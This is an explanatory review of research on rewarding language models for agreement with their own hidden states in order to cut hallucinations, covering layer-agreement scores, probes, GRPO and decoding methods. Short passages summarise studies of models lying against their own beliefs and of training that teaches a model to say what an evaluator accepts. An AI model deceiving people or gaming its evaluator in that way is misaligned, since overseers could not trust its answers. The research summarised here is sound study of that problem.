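# Rewarding a language model for agreement with its own internal representations: can it improve factual accuracy?

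## What does it mean to reward a model with its own internal representations?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. One proposed remedy uses the model's internal representations, or hidden states, which are the numbers that its successive layers produce while computing each word of an answer. These numbers sometimes carry information about whether the answer is correct. The remedy turns that information into a score and uses the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely. For example, the score might measure how strongly the intermediate layers already point to the answer that the final layer gives. If high-scoring answers are true more often than low-scoring ones, the trained model should state fewer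 falsehoods without anyone having to look up facts.

The idea belongs to a larger family of methods in which a model evaluates its own output and then revises either the output or itself. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) surveys these methods and uses "internal consistency" for consistency in finished answers, in the choice of the next word, or in the hidden states. The term is also used more narrowly for the share of intermediate layers whose decoded answer equals the final answer. Agreement among several answers sampled from the same model is called self-consistency, and it can be measured without looking inside the model. The survey also proposes a hypothesis called "Consistency Is (Almost) Correctness", where the "almost" matters because a model can be consistent and still wrong.

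### From a question to a word

Take the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through the layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the transformer, the design behind most current language models, as a running sum that each layer adds to. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step works on the token's own vector. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified,

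$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state of one token at layer $\ell$. For a sense of scale, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A prompt of eight tokens therefore yields 256 hidden states, about a million numbers, before the first word of the answer appears.

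The next word depends directly on just one of those vectors, the last token's hidden state at the last layer. Attention runs only backwards, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt. The model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a raw score for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

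$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L))$$

If "German" has a probability of 0.9, a model that samples from these probabilities will continue with "German" nine times in ten. Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so one can also apply this last step to an earlier layer and see which word would be most probable there. This is the starting point for measuring agreement between layers.

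*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the Merkel prompt as its running example. It summarises earlier research as describing three stages that lead to the answer "German". First, early attention layers gather the pieces of the name onto its last token. Early feed-forward layers then load facts about Merkel from the model's weights into that token's hidden state. Finally, the last token of the prompt extracts the wanted attribute from that hidden state.

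Hochman and colleagues tested which layers the loading stage needs. They copied Merkel's representation at one layer over all the higher ones. In their worked illustration, the model still answers "German" when they do this from layer 9 on. Below that point, they swapped in hidden states from a parallel prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English", and kept only the layers whose replacement made the right answer disappear. For most facts, the remaining layers were not consecutive, and at least one other set of layers, deeper and longer, also worked. So a fact does not sit in a single layer where it could be read off, and an early layer that does not yet produce "German" is not evidence against that answer.

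A model recalls false facts by the same mechanism as true ones. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes the loading step as an association stored in the weights, in which activity along a direction that stands for Michael Jordan triggers activity along one that stands for playing basketball. Beckmann notes that these associations are whatever training happened to leave behind, and that they can be wrong.

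### Training by reward

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, the model in training (the policy) answers a question, a scoring rule gives the answer a reward, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters so that better answers become more probable. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, write the goal as the expected reward $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ over the answers $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to a question $x$, and the direction of the adjustment as

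$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Training pushes up the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward $R(y)$. If all rewards are positive, this includes bad answers. Subtracting a baseline helps because only better-than-expected answers are then pushed up. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second large model to estimate that baseline.

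Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second model. It samples a group of answers to the same question and takes their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer $i$, the number that decides whether its probability rises or falls, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The DeepSeekMath experiments used groups of 64. A clipping rule limits how far any one update can move the policy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps two sets of model weights in memory, while PPO needs three.

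Suppose a model answers the Merkel question four times and the scoring rule gives the answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so the advantages are roughly +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. This would happen even if all four answers were false because, as *CoRPO* (2025) stresses, GRPO measures an answer against the other sampled answers and not against absolute correctness. The outcome therefore depends on whether the scoring rule puts the answers in the right order.

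*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group in which most answers get the same score contributes almost nothing to the update, even if most of them are wrong. Scores computed from hidden states are continuous and will seldom tie exactly, but when they are very close, dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies differences that may be pure noise. For example, scores of 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499 yield advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

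The standard objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, multiplied by a weight (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). It grows when the policy assigns high probability to text that the reference model assigned low probability, which discourages the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. But the penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If the original model assigned 95% probability to a false answer, the penalty discourages the policy from moving away from that answer.

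### Reading and grading a signal

Researchers usually read a property out of hidden states with a probe, which is a small classifier. They collect hidden states from many answers, label each answer as correct or incorrect, and train the probe to predict the label from the hidden states. They keep the probe small so that it can succeed only if the information is already there in accessible form. A large classifier might learn the task by itself.

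*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) puts the whole proposal into practice with such probes. One probe uses the hidden states across a single claim in a long answer to estimate the probability that the claim is a hallucination. On held-out data it reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means that it gives a randomly chosen hallucinated claim a higher probability of being a hallucination than a randomly chosen supported claim 94% of the time. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

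A probe's calibration is separate from its AUROC. A probe is well calibrated if, among the claims to which it gives a 70% chance of being hallucinations, about 70% really are. A score that gave every true answer 0.52 and every false one 0.51 would have a perfect AUROC but poor calibration. It would still work as a reward in plain GRPO, because adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change the advantages. Calibration matters when the trainer sets a threshold on the score or combines it with something else. Prasad and colleagues did both. Their policy reconsiders a claim when the hallucination probe's score passes a threshold, and the reward for its revision is a probe score multiplied by ratings of legibility and substance.

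AUROC can be misleading when choosing a reward, because researchers usually compute it over answers to many different questions, while GRPO compares answers to the same question. Suppose a signal is high for all answers to easy questions and low for all answers to hard ones. Its AUROC will be fairly high, because most answers to easy questions are correct and most answers to hard ones are not. But the signal doesn't distinguish better from worse answers to the same question, so training on it would teach the model nothing about facts.

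### True, honest, faithful

"Fewer falsehoods" sounds like a single aim, but three different properties hide behind it.

A statement is factually accurate if it is true, and honest if the speaker believes it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the speaker's own picture of the world, given what the speaker has observed. Its example is a football referee deciding whether a player is offside, who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If a linesman wrongly signals offside and the referee passes the call on, the call is honest but false, and nobody in the referee's position could have done better.

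What a language model "holds" needs a working definition. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms, treat a stable answer as its belief, and then check whether the model contradicts that answer when it has a reason to lie. Across 27 models of the time, they found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60).

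Rewarding a model for answers that agree with its internal representations appears to reward honesty. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into dishonesty, where a model's answer does not convey what it represents internally as true, and capability failures, where that internal representation is wrong. An agreement reward can clearly target dishonesty. It cannot supply a fact that the weights do not contain, although it might train a model to express uncertainty when its hidden states show it. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question, but the user does not know whether a given model meets that condition for a given question.

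Friedl and colleagues also give an argument for using a model's internal states. They prove that training on feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is never wrong during training. The agent may have learned to say what the evaluator would accept, which looks the same as honesty until the evaluator gets a question wrong. Feedback from hidden states is not purely behavioural, so the theorem does not rule it out. But the theorem does not show that such feedback works, and they list it under future research.

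Faithfulness is agreement with a document the user has supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article said the agency approved it in 2019. If the article had the year wrong, a summary could repeat the mistake and still be faithful. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats conflict with world knowledge and conflict with the given text as different types of hallucination. Reducing one does not necessarily reduce the other. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), for example, derives a reward from the model's attention heads in a system that answers from retrieved documents, where faithfulness is the main concern.

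### Where the truth labels come in

Reinforcement learning has worked best where answers are easy to check. A program can compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. No such program exists for open-ended factual prose, so a person, or more often another language model with a search engine, has to extract each claim and look it up. Prasad and colleagues counted about 64 checkable claims in the average answer that Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, gave to their long-form questions. If training samples 64 answers to a question, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the checker has to judge about 4,000 claims for that one question in each round.

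Checking only the final answer takes less work, but it leaves the rest of the text without supervision. Li and Ng compared models before and after large-scale reinforcement learning, or training on long reasoning texts derived from it, and found markedly more hallucination afterwards on three benchmarks. They also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning-trained counterpart DeepSeek-R1 did not, and found that most of R1's errors came from false steps in its reasoning.

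Methods differ in how much outside information about truth they use, and papers on "internal" or "self-supervised" rewards do not always make this clear. Those that use the most rely on labels throughout training. In Ren, Qiao and colleagues' *KnowRL* (2025), a judge model splits each piece of reasoning into atomic facts and checks each one against a knowledge base. The reward includes the share of facts that pass, plus 2 points for a correct final answer, 1 for an explicit refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Li and Ng's method scores each sentence of the reasoning as supported by the evidence (1), neutral (0) or contradicted (−1). It can reverse the sign of the advantage for the tokens in that sentence, so that a supported sentence in a low-scoring answer still gains probability.

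Other methods use external labels once, to calibrate an internal signal to the truth. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims and attempted corrections, then trained probes on those labels. During reinforcement learning, they used only the probes to assess whether corrections were sound, at roughly a hundredth of what Gemini would have cost. The probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text, so training the policy cannot alter the probes or the model they read. This copy serves a different purpose from the frozen reference model in the drift penalty, even where the two have the same weights.

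Label-free methods use no outside information about which answers are true, and only they are strictly self-supervised. A fixed formula for layer agreement would qualify. Majority voting, which treats the most frequent of several sampled answers as correct, also qualifies, although it uses the written answers rather than hidden states. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared GRPO on true labels with GRPO on majority votes. With the votes, performance improved at first and then rapidly deteriorated, and the votes became less and less accurate before the collapse. Excluding the wrong votes stabilised training, but identifying them requires the true labels. Researchers can easily overlook smaller uses of labels, such as checking accuracy on a labelled test set to choose the best layers for an agreement score or the best moment to stop training.

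## How is agreement between inner layers and the final answer measured?

Researchers measure layer agreement by comparing an intermediate hidden state with the final answer. They can either decode the hidden state into a word and check whether it matches the final answer, or measure the angle between hidden state vectors. Neither method needs truth labels, but both involve choices, such as which layers to include, that researchers often make using labelled data.

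### Decoding a layer before the last

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies the model's last decoding step at an earlier layer $\ell$ (logits are the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities):

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell))$$

Each layer adds an update to a running sum, so this is equivalent to setting all the remaining updates to zero. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, describes the result as the prediction the model would make if it had to answer at that layer. For the prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue, the lens might give unrelated words at first, then names of various languages, then "German" from some layer onwards.

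The same paper warns that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top-ranked word. This fits the finding by Hochman and colleagues that a fact can be scattered across layers, none of which yields the answer on its own.

The logit lens hardly works on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input word. Even where the lens works, it is biased. Averaged over a large body of text, it gives certain words more probability than the final layer does. This bias was 4 or 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B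 differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

One cause is that different layers represent the same thing in different ways, as if they used different coordinates. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues therefore translates each layer's hidden state before decoding it:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ are learned separately for each layer, on ordinary text, to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The training target is the model's output rather than the truth, so the method needs no labels. The method greatly reduced the bias. Translators learned on LLaMA 13B also worked fairly well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, which is encouraging for using a lens on a model that is changing during training.

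But the tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final layer's predictions, which makes it awkward for measuring how far an earlier layer agrees with them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that the learned translations may hide intermediate steps and yield predictions that merely resemble the final output. It also cites evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. The tuned lens's output is not always easier to read, either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tried a simplified version that rescales the numbers in a hidden state without mixing them. The effects were small, but the decoded words became less readable on four of six models.

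### Counting the layers that match

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, turned the logit lens into a score. They decode an answer $\hat{y}^\ell$ from every layer and count how many of the intermediate ones match the final answer $\hat{y}^L$:

$$\text{InternalConsistency} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^\ell = \hat{y}^L\}$$

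The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A model with 32 layers has 31 intermediate ones. If 24 of them match the final answer, the score is 24/31, or 0.77. If the model gets a different question wrong and 30 intermediate layers match the wrong answer, the score is 30/31, or 0.97. The formula doesn't include whether the answer is true, so only observation can show whether high scores go with true answers. A later section covers how often confident errors score well.

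The score also depends on how many answers are possible. If the only options are "True" and "False", a layer with no relevant information will still match the final answer about half the time, so fifteen such layers would add seven or eight matches by chance. If the whole vocabulary is allowed, chance matches become rare, but many layers don't produce an answer. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) examined fake-news detectors that reply with the letter A or B, and found that the top word in the middle layers was often an ordinary word rather than one of those letters. A test like that can restrict the choice to the permitted answers, but an open question has no such list.

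Xie and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama-2 and two Mistral models, all of which are now old. They used four datasets in true-or-false form: BoolQ (questions about a passage), CoinFlip (tracking a coin as people flip it or don't), and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProofWriter. They had to correct for the bias of the lens before counting matches. On PrOntoQA, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question, so without a correction it would have matched every final answer of "True" and none of "False".

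They applied the correction to each layer separately. For each layer, they computed the probability of "True" for every question in the dataset, found the median, and counted the layer's answer as "True" only if its probability was at or above that median. This doesn't require an answer key for individual questions, but it does assume that half the right answers are "True", which held because they had balanced the datasets. The correction therefore relies on a small piece of outside information about the truth that isn't available for a stream of open questions.

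They then sampled 40 chains of reasoning for each question, added up the scores of the chains that led to each answer, and chose the answer with the larger total. Compared with greedy decoding, which produces a single answer by always taking the most probable next token, average accuracy rose by 1.8 points (Llama-2-7B) to 4.9 points (Mistral-7B). Most of the gain came from sampling 40 chains. Mistral-7B got 71.2% with greedy decoding, 74.6% with a plain majority vote, and 76.1% when the votes were weighted by internal consistency. Across the four models, the weighting added 0.6 to 1.7 points to the plain vote. With a different prompting method, which first breaks each question into simpler ones, it added 0.1 to 1.2 points.

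Learning a separate weight for each layer from 500 held-out examples per dataset added roughly another point. This version does require labels, although weights learned on PrOntoQA alone did about as well on the other three datasets.

In one of their examples, the score ranks correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning, as a reward would need to do. They picked this example because the score worked on it. Mistral-7B had to work out whether Polly, a made-up creature called a jompus, is "amenable". A correct chain of reasoning scored 0.875, while a chain that invented the rule "Jompuses are impuses" and reached the wrong answer scored 0.656. GRPO likewise compares the scores of answers to the same question.

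Asking the models to reason before answering made them more accurate but lowered their internal consistency. An answer given without reasoning can therefore have higher layer agreement than a reasoned one and still be less likely to be right, so scores are comparable only between answers that the model produced in the same way.

### Tests on newer models

Later research has mostly tested measures similar to this score. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, gave multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets to five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-Nemo. They used the tuned lens to find the layer at which the final answer became the top prediction and remained so. The earlier this happens, the more layers agree with the final answer, so this measure is nearly the same as internal consistency.

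Wrong answers tended to settle at only slightly later layers than right ones. The correlation between settling later and being wrong was positive in 81 of the 85 combinations of model and test, but about two thirds of the correlations were below 0.3, and none reached 0.5. BoolQ with the passage removed is probably the most relevant test for factual accuracy, because a model has to answer from memory. The correlations there ranged from −0.17 to 0.16. Kim and colleagues also found some evidence that the gap between right and wrong answers widens on tasks that a model is good at, although the trend was statistically significant in only two of the five models. If that trend holds up, layer agreement would be most informative where models make the fewest mistakes.

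It is unclear whether the intermediate layers add anything to the last one. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) used the logit lens to measure the probability of the top word at each layer. This probability predicted correctness several layers before the end, but it separated right from wrong answers most clearly at the final layer, where no lens is needed.

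### Comparing the vectors

The second approach skips decoding. In *Listen to the Layers*, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that representations in the middle layers are stable when the model recalls a fact successfully and unstable when recall fails. They average the hidden states of the tokens in a span of text at each layer $j$ to get one vector, $H_j$. They then use cosine distance to measure how much this vector changes direction across layers. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

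One of their two scores compares neighbouring middle layers, and the other compares each middle layer with the last layer $L$:

$$D_{\text{neighbour}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=m}^{n-1}\left(1-\cos(H_j,H_{j+1})\right)$$

$$D_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=m}^{n}\left(1-\cos(H_j,H_L)\right)$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the first and last of the $N$ middle layers, which are layers 10 to 21 in a 32-layer model. The two scores can differ a lot. Suppose the vector turns by 5 degrees per layer, always in the same direction. The distance between neighbouring layers is then only 0.004, but a layer 12 steps before the last is 60 degrees from it, a distance of 0.5. Steady progress towards an answer can therefore look stable on the first score but unstable on the second.

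The scores feed into a decoder called CoCoA, a procedure for choosing the words of an answer that involves no training. Where several next tokens are plausible, it writes out a candidate span of text from each of them. In the version that did best, it then keeps the span with the highest value of

$$\log p_S\,(1+\alpha D)$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of the span, $D$ is either disagreement score, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is negative, so more disagreement means a lower value. With $\alpha = 1$, a span with a log-probability of −2.0 and a disagreement of 0.3 gets −2.6. It loses to a less probable span with −2.2 and 0.1, which gets −2.42.

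Subbalakshmi and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Their prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and such refusals counted as truthful. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they call Llama-3-8b, using the neighbour score:

| Decoding | Truthful | Refusals | Truthful, leaving out refusals | Truthful × informative |
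|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 66.0% | 13.5% | 60.7% | 37.8% |
| Choosing spans, penalty set to zero | 76.25% | 23.3% | 71.9% | 42.2% |
| Choosing spans, penalty on ($\alpha=1$) | 80.0% | 22.1% | 73.7% | 50.2% |

In the middle row, the penalty is zero, so the disagreement score has no effect and the decoder only compares the probabilities of whole spans instead of single tokens. Comparing spans alone accounts for about 10 of the 14 points of extra truthfulness. The disagreement score accounts for the other 3.75, or less than 2 excluding refusals. It contributes more to the last column, about 8 of the 12 points, because the answers became more informative.

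Even the 3.75-point gain is uncertain. As the penalty weight rose from 1 to 100, truthfulness varied between 76.7% and 81.0% with no clear trend, so changing the weight mattered about as much as adding the penalty. On Mistral-7B, truthfulness was slightly lower with CoCoA (71.9%) than with greedy decoding (72.75%).

### Other things that can agree

Layer agreement is easy to confuse with three other signals. Self-consistency compares several finished answers. Token confidence is the probability the final layer assigns to the words of the answer, and involves no comparison between layers. Probe–answer agreement means that a probe trained on labelled examples rates the model's statement as true.

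In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested a version of each as a hallucination detector on Llama-3.3-70B, using TruthfulQA and HaluBench, which consists of freely written answers to questions from several fields. They measured layer agreement by the cosine distance between the hidden states 60% and 85% of the way through the model.

| Signal | What it uses | Truth labels | AUROC on TruthfulQA | AUROC on HaluBench |
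|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer agreement (cosine) | Hidden states at two depths | None | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Self-consistency | Ten extra sampled answers | None | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Token confidence | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | None | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Probe–answer agreement | Hidden state at one layer, and a probe | Once, to train the probe | 0.75 | 0.91 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the three label-free signals did badly. Taken at face value, the 0.31 is worse than guessing, because hallucinated answers usually changed less between the two layers than sound ones did. Rewarding agreement on those questions would have rewarded hallucination. This result covers only one pair of layers in one model, and the measure differs from the count of matching layers.

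Some of the probe's lead may also come from the wording of the answers. A baseline that used only the wording, with no access to hidden states, reached 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on HaluBench.

### Which layers, and which words?

The model's structure makes late layers almost certain to agree with the final one. The last two hidden states differ by a single update, and if that update is a tenth as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the two states is still 0.995. The same problem arises when comparing answers decoded from each layer. If an answer ranks first at layer 20 of 32 and stays there, layers 20 to 31 add 12 matches. Kim and colleagues found that right and wrong answers settle at similar depths, so most of these matches raise the score for both without helping to tell them apart.

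A measure that leaves out the late layers needs a cutoff. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a separate hallucination detector on each of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, and the AUROC peaked at 0.877 around layer 20. In one comparison of CoCoA on TruthfulQA, using layers 10 to 21 gave 79.25% truthfulness with 21% refusals, while using all the layers gave 76.5% with 35% refusals. Researchers can only find the best range by checking against known answers, so a method's performance can depend on labeled data even if its formula contains no labels.

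Measuring agreement also requires choosing which tokens to score. Xie and colleagues chose datasets where the whole answer is one token, "True" or "False", but a biography has no such token. Even short factual answers are hard to score, because names often take up several tokens and a layer that favours "german" over "German" would count as disagreeing.

Most tokens in a long answer are easy to predict, so an average over all tokens would mostly reflect those, and an answer could raise its score by including more filler. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, looked at how LLaMA-7B produced a sentence about Wole Soyinka, the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. For words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, the prediction hardly changed after the middle layers. For the name and the year, it was still changing in the last few layers. CoCoA averages over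 spans, which reduces the influence of easy tokens but doesn't remove it. Scoring only the facts requires finding them first, and Prasad and colleagues use trained probes to do this.

### When late change is a good sign

If predictions keep changing in the late layers exactly where the model is supplying a fact, as in the Soyinka example, disagreement between layers might be a sign of knowledge rather than confusion. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) is based on this idea, so it uses the differences between layers in nearly the opposite way from an agreement score.

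Chuang and colleagues illustrate it with the capital of Washington state. "Seattle" is a plausible continuation and has a high probability at every layer. The probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", starts low and climbs in the upper layers. At each step, DoLa takes the final layer's distribution $q_N$ and looks for the earlier layer $M$, within a chosen range, whose distribution differs from it most. It then scores each token $x$ by how much its probability has grown in between:

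$$\text{score}(x) = \log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)}$$

Suppose the early layer gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.50 and "Olympia" 0.05, and the final layer gives them 0.45 and 0.40. Greedy decoding would choose "Seattle". But DoLa scores tokens by how much their probability changes between the layers. "Seattle" has shrunk by a tenth while "Olympia" has grown eightfold, so when DoLa turns the scores back into probabilities, "Olympia" gets about 90%. DoLa also excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the final layer's top probability, because otherwise a very unlikely word could win by growing from almost nothing. Rewarding layer agreement would instead favour "Seattle", which has a high probability in both layers.

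On the original LLaMA models, DoLa raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points. It has been less reliable on newer models. In tests by Subbalakshmi and colleagues, the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose from 37.8% to 44.1% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but fell from 42.7% to 27.5% on Qwen2.5-14B, which refused more than half the questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the same Qwen model's rate of exactly correct answers dropped from 48% to 39%.

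More recent work supports the idea behind it, though on reasoning tasks. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) decoded a prediction from every layer for each token in long solutions by GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They called a token "deep-thinking" if its prediction came close to the final one only in about the last 15% of layers. When they sorted the solutions into five bins by their share of deep-thinking tokens, bins with a larger share tended to be more accurate. The average correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.53 for token confidence.

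That figure makes the measure look more reliable than it is, because a correlation over five bins smooths away most of the variation between individual solutions. For Qwen3 on one year's mathematics competition, the correlation was instead −0.66. Filler words also settle early, so a solution with a high share of late-settling tokens may just contain less padding. Still, for these models, a reward for early agreement would mostly have favored less accurate solutions.

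DoLa and CoCoA could both be partly right, because they don't always use the same layers. CoCoA penalises instability in the middle third of the layers. DoLa worked best on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions when it compared the final layer with others in the upper part of the network, but on longer texts and reasoning problems it did best with the lower layers. Perhaps when a model knows a fact well, its middle layers are stable and the fact then replaces a more obvious word near the final layer. But nobody has shown this to hold across models and tasks, and the 0.31 on HaluBench suggests that even the sign of the relationship can't be assumed. Before using layer agreement as a reward, one would have to check on labelled questions whether more agreement means more accurate answers.

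## Do models hold correct answers that they fail to give?

An agreement reward can fix a wrong answer only if the model's hidden states indicate the correct one. Suppose an internal signal and the final answer differ on 100 questions. If the signal is right on 50 of them and the answer on 20, training the model to follow the signal could gain a net 30 correct answers, or lose 30 if those numbers were reversed. When the signal and the answer already agree, the reward only makes the model more confident, whether the answer is true or false.

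The model also has to generate the correct answer during training. GRPO can't directly reinforce an answer that never appears in the sampled group, even if the hidden states clearly indicate it.

### Probes that beat the model's output

In their 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying", Azaria and Mitchell made an early argument that models encode more than they state. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they fed true and false statements to two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, and trained a small neural network to predict from the hidden states whether a statement was true. They tried five layers, from the 16th to the last. To check that the network generalized, they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth.

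It is easier for a model to recognise a false statement than to hold the correct answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that a classifier may succeed by detecting uncertainty, and that evidence against one answer does not identify the right one. For example, a model's hidden states could indicate that "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is doubtful without favouring Canberra.

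In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared a probe with the model's own output on the same questions. They used two models that are now very old and three datasets of two-choice questions: BoolQ, SciQ (school science) and CREAK (true and false claims about well-known things).

| Model | Answer taken from | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Output | 61.8% | 76.1% | 51.1% |
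| GPT2-XL | Probe | 62.9% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| GPT-J | Output | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-J | Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |

With two options, exactly one of the probe and the output is right whenever they disagree, so the difference in their accuracy is the net gain from following the probe. For GPT-J on BoolQ, that gain is 0.7 points. If the two disagreed on a fifth of the questions, the probe would have been right in only 52% of the disagreements. The gain on CREAK is over 20 points, but the output there was no better than chance, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the result.

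Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model's output was confidently wrong were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. They were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. More often, when the two disagreed, one of them was unsure, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration.

The comparison also favours the probe because the probe was trained on labelled examples and the model was not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the correct answers, its output beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Someone with enough labels to train a probe may therefore do as well by fine-tuning the model on them. The probe read the last layer, so its lead over the model without fine-tuning is not evidence that earlier layers are more accurate than later ones.

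### Picking out the right answer among samples

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, ran a test much closer to what a reward has to do. They sampled 30 answers to each question, scored each with a linear probe trained on labelled answers, and kept the highest-scoring one. The probe read the hidden state at the words of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, probing there gave an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response.

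On the same model and dataset, the benefit of choosing by probe depended heavily on what the 30 samples looked like:

| The 30 samples | Greedy decoding | Majority vote | Highest probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Correct and wrong answers about equally often | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, at least one correct | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, with the correct one at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
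| All questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |

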